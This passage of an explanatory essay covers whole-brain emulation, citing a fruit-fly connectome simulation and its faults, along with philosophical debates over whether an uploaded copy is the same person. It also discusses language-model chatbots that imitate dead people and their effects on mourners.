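| Random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |
| The fly's own leg commands, replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The gap between the first two rows is strong evidence that the particular pattern of connections matters. Very crude neurons were also enough for a complicated task, which counts against a strict reading of the complexity barrier. But Minnick and colleagues chose the rules that turn nerve activity into steps and turns, so some of the success may come from those rules.

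Other results support Heudin's point about details. A fly jumps to escape when a large neuron, the giant fibre, activates the motor neuron for its jumping muscle. In the model, the giant fibre failed to activate that motor neuron. The connectome did not include gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells that help to carry this signal in a real fly. The step worked once the team added a substitute connection by hand. In the model's memory centre, an odour activated 68% of one class of neurons, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly. The team had to cut the output of one group of cells to 15% of its original strength to bring the typical figure down to about 7%. Stimulating a steering neuron on one side would turn the simulated fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. Even when the model produced the right behaviour, it sometimes did so through the wrong mechanism,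 which does not meet the definition of emulation.

Each of these faults has a specific cause or correction, so the barrier looks more like a long list of unknowns than a law of nature. But the team could recognise the faults only because biologists had already measured what living flies do. The method may not transfer easily to an individual human. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that wiring determines much of what they do, while learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex. A copy of a particular person would have to reproduce that person's learned connections accurately, and no other brain could serve as a reference for their memories.

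The replay result also bears on Heudin's other objection, that an upload would be a brain in a jar, because the simulated fly needed constant feedback from its surroundings to find anything. The neuroscientist Gregor Thut makes a similar point about people in CNRS Le Journal's *Peut-on télécharger son esprit ?*. He thinks recreating someone's identity would require the circuits for memory, consciousness and the feeling of being one with one's body. An emulation project would therefore have to supply a convincing body as well as a brain. The fly experiments show that engineers can do this in a rudimentary way.

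Experts disagree about whether mind uploading is only a matter of time. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now expect human brain emulation to happen eventually, probably in a few decades. *Silicon soul* quotes a similar forecast from Kurzweil, who said in 2013 that whole minds would be on computers in "just over 30 years", but it calls electronic immortality a vain dream. Ila Fiete, a professor of brain and cognitive sciences at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that she thinks "consciousness transfer could be possible". In 2025, brain emulation for mice and humans was still at the proof-of-concept stage, so any date is extrapolated from work on much smaller nervous systems.

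### Whether a copy is the same person

Even a perfect emulation might not save anyone's life. Suppose a scanner leaves the brain unharmed, and a copy with all the person's memories wakes up in a computer while the original gets up and goes home. The person who went home is surely the original, so the copy must be someone else. Now suppose the scan kills the original. The copy is the same as in the first case, so it is hard to see how the original's death could change who the copy is. If this argument, which Chalmers set out in his 2014 essay, is right, the person has died and left a duplicate behind. An article on the Lifeboat Foundation site likewise concludes that uploading may preserve memories and personality but won't transfer consciousness or make anyone immortal.

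Chalmers also gave the main reply, a thought experiment in which surgeons replace 1% of a brain each month with circuits that do the same job. The patient stays awake and notices no difference. If no single month's operation ends the person's life, the person is still there after 100 months, with an entirely artificial brain. Chalmers was more confident that people would survive this process than a destructive scan.

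One can object that small changes add up. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, yet eventually no heap remains. A defender can answer that the patient's thoughts and memories continue throughout, whereas the heap shrinks. Someone who believes identity depends on living tissue will not accept this answer, because the tissue shrinks as the heap does.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has memories, intentions and a character that continue one's own, even if that person is not identical to oneself. A good replica would meet this condition, so on his view dying and leaving a replica would be about as good as ordinary survival. People who fear death as the end of their own experience tend to find this unconvincing, but it explains why two copies need not be a paradox, since both can continue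 the same life without being identical to each other.

The reply that a mind could be transferred gradually does not apply to the technology researchers are developing, because electron microscopy requires a dead, sliced brain. It fits older proposals better, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 suggestions that a surgeon might transfer a mind through an open skull, or that cables might connect a computer to the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. *« Uploaded to the cloud… Sounds like heaven ! »* adds that a digital mind could be copied and saved like any other program, which brings back the problem of duplicates even after a gradual transfer. Heudin's quoted objections do not depend on any of these points.

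### Chatbots of the dead

Imitating a person does not require scanning their brain. Eternime, which launched in 2014, the year of Heudin's book, promised users a digital avatar that would outlive them. ISPR's *Telepresence after death via Facebook, avatars and more* quotes the company's claim that people in the future could interact with users' memories and ideas "almost as if they were talking to you". Caccamo's *Eternime ou simuler les morts par le biais d’agents conversationnels « intelligents »* (2021) dates the project to 2014–2020 and analyses it as an "imaginary medium", meaning one that exists mainly in people's hopes and expectations.

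Large language models have made such a service much easier to build. A developer starts with a model that can already hold a conversation and collects the dead person's emails, texts and recordings. The simplest method is to begin each conversation with a short description of the person and some sample messages, so that the model continues in the same style. A more elaborate system searches the archive whenever the user writes and gives the model the most relevant passages. The developer can also train the model further on the archive, or add a synthetic voice and a moving face. In every version, the model fills gaps in the archive with the kinds of things people usually say about a wedding or an illness, so it can produce a tender recollection of an event that never happened. This is the weakness of the diary model, and a grieving user may find it hard to notice.

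The result can still affect people strongly. House of Ethics' *La data peut-elle mourir?* discusses a 2021 newspaper story about a 33-year-old man, deep in mourning, who turned to an online platform of this kind. The media equation, a theory Heudin had recommended to designers of artificial characters, may explain such attachments. It holds that people react socially to media without conscious effort and that "what seems true is more important than what is true". A user can therefore know that a program is writing the messages and still feel that a particular person has answered. Heudin was writing about interactive characters in general, so applying the theory to mourning is an inference.

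Heudin's remarks on the uncanny valley imply a limit to imitations of the dead. A widow might reject an imitation over one wrong pet name, even if a stranger would accept it. If details matter more as the likeness improves, a talking video portrait can fail in more ways than a few lines of text, which leave the reader to imagine the voice.

Funerals and other rites help mourners accept a death, and a convincing imitation of a dead parent that replies every evening may make that harder. It may also comfort someone who had no chance to say goodbye. One man's story is not enough to show which effect is more common, and people who seek out such a service may already differ from other mourners.

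Whether a digital afterlife benefits the dead person depends on whether anyone is there to experience it. In the 2019 talk that Societe Generale reported, Heudin accepted that a machine can "even embody" emotions but doubted that it feels them. If he is right, a chatbot that writes "I miss you" does not miss anyone, and its existence does not prolong anyone's life. When Heudin played a machine answering the Proust questionnaire, he had it reply "I am immortal" to the question of how it would like to die, but he was speaking in character, so the reply is not evidence that he believed in digital immortality.

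His 2019 view is hard to reconcile with the book's image of the brain in a jar, which implies that an upload would have an inner life. The two positions are compatible if he thought a detailed copy of a brain might feel what an ordinary program cannot. He may also have meant the image only to help readers imagine a mind without a body.
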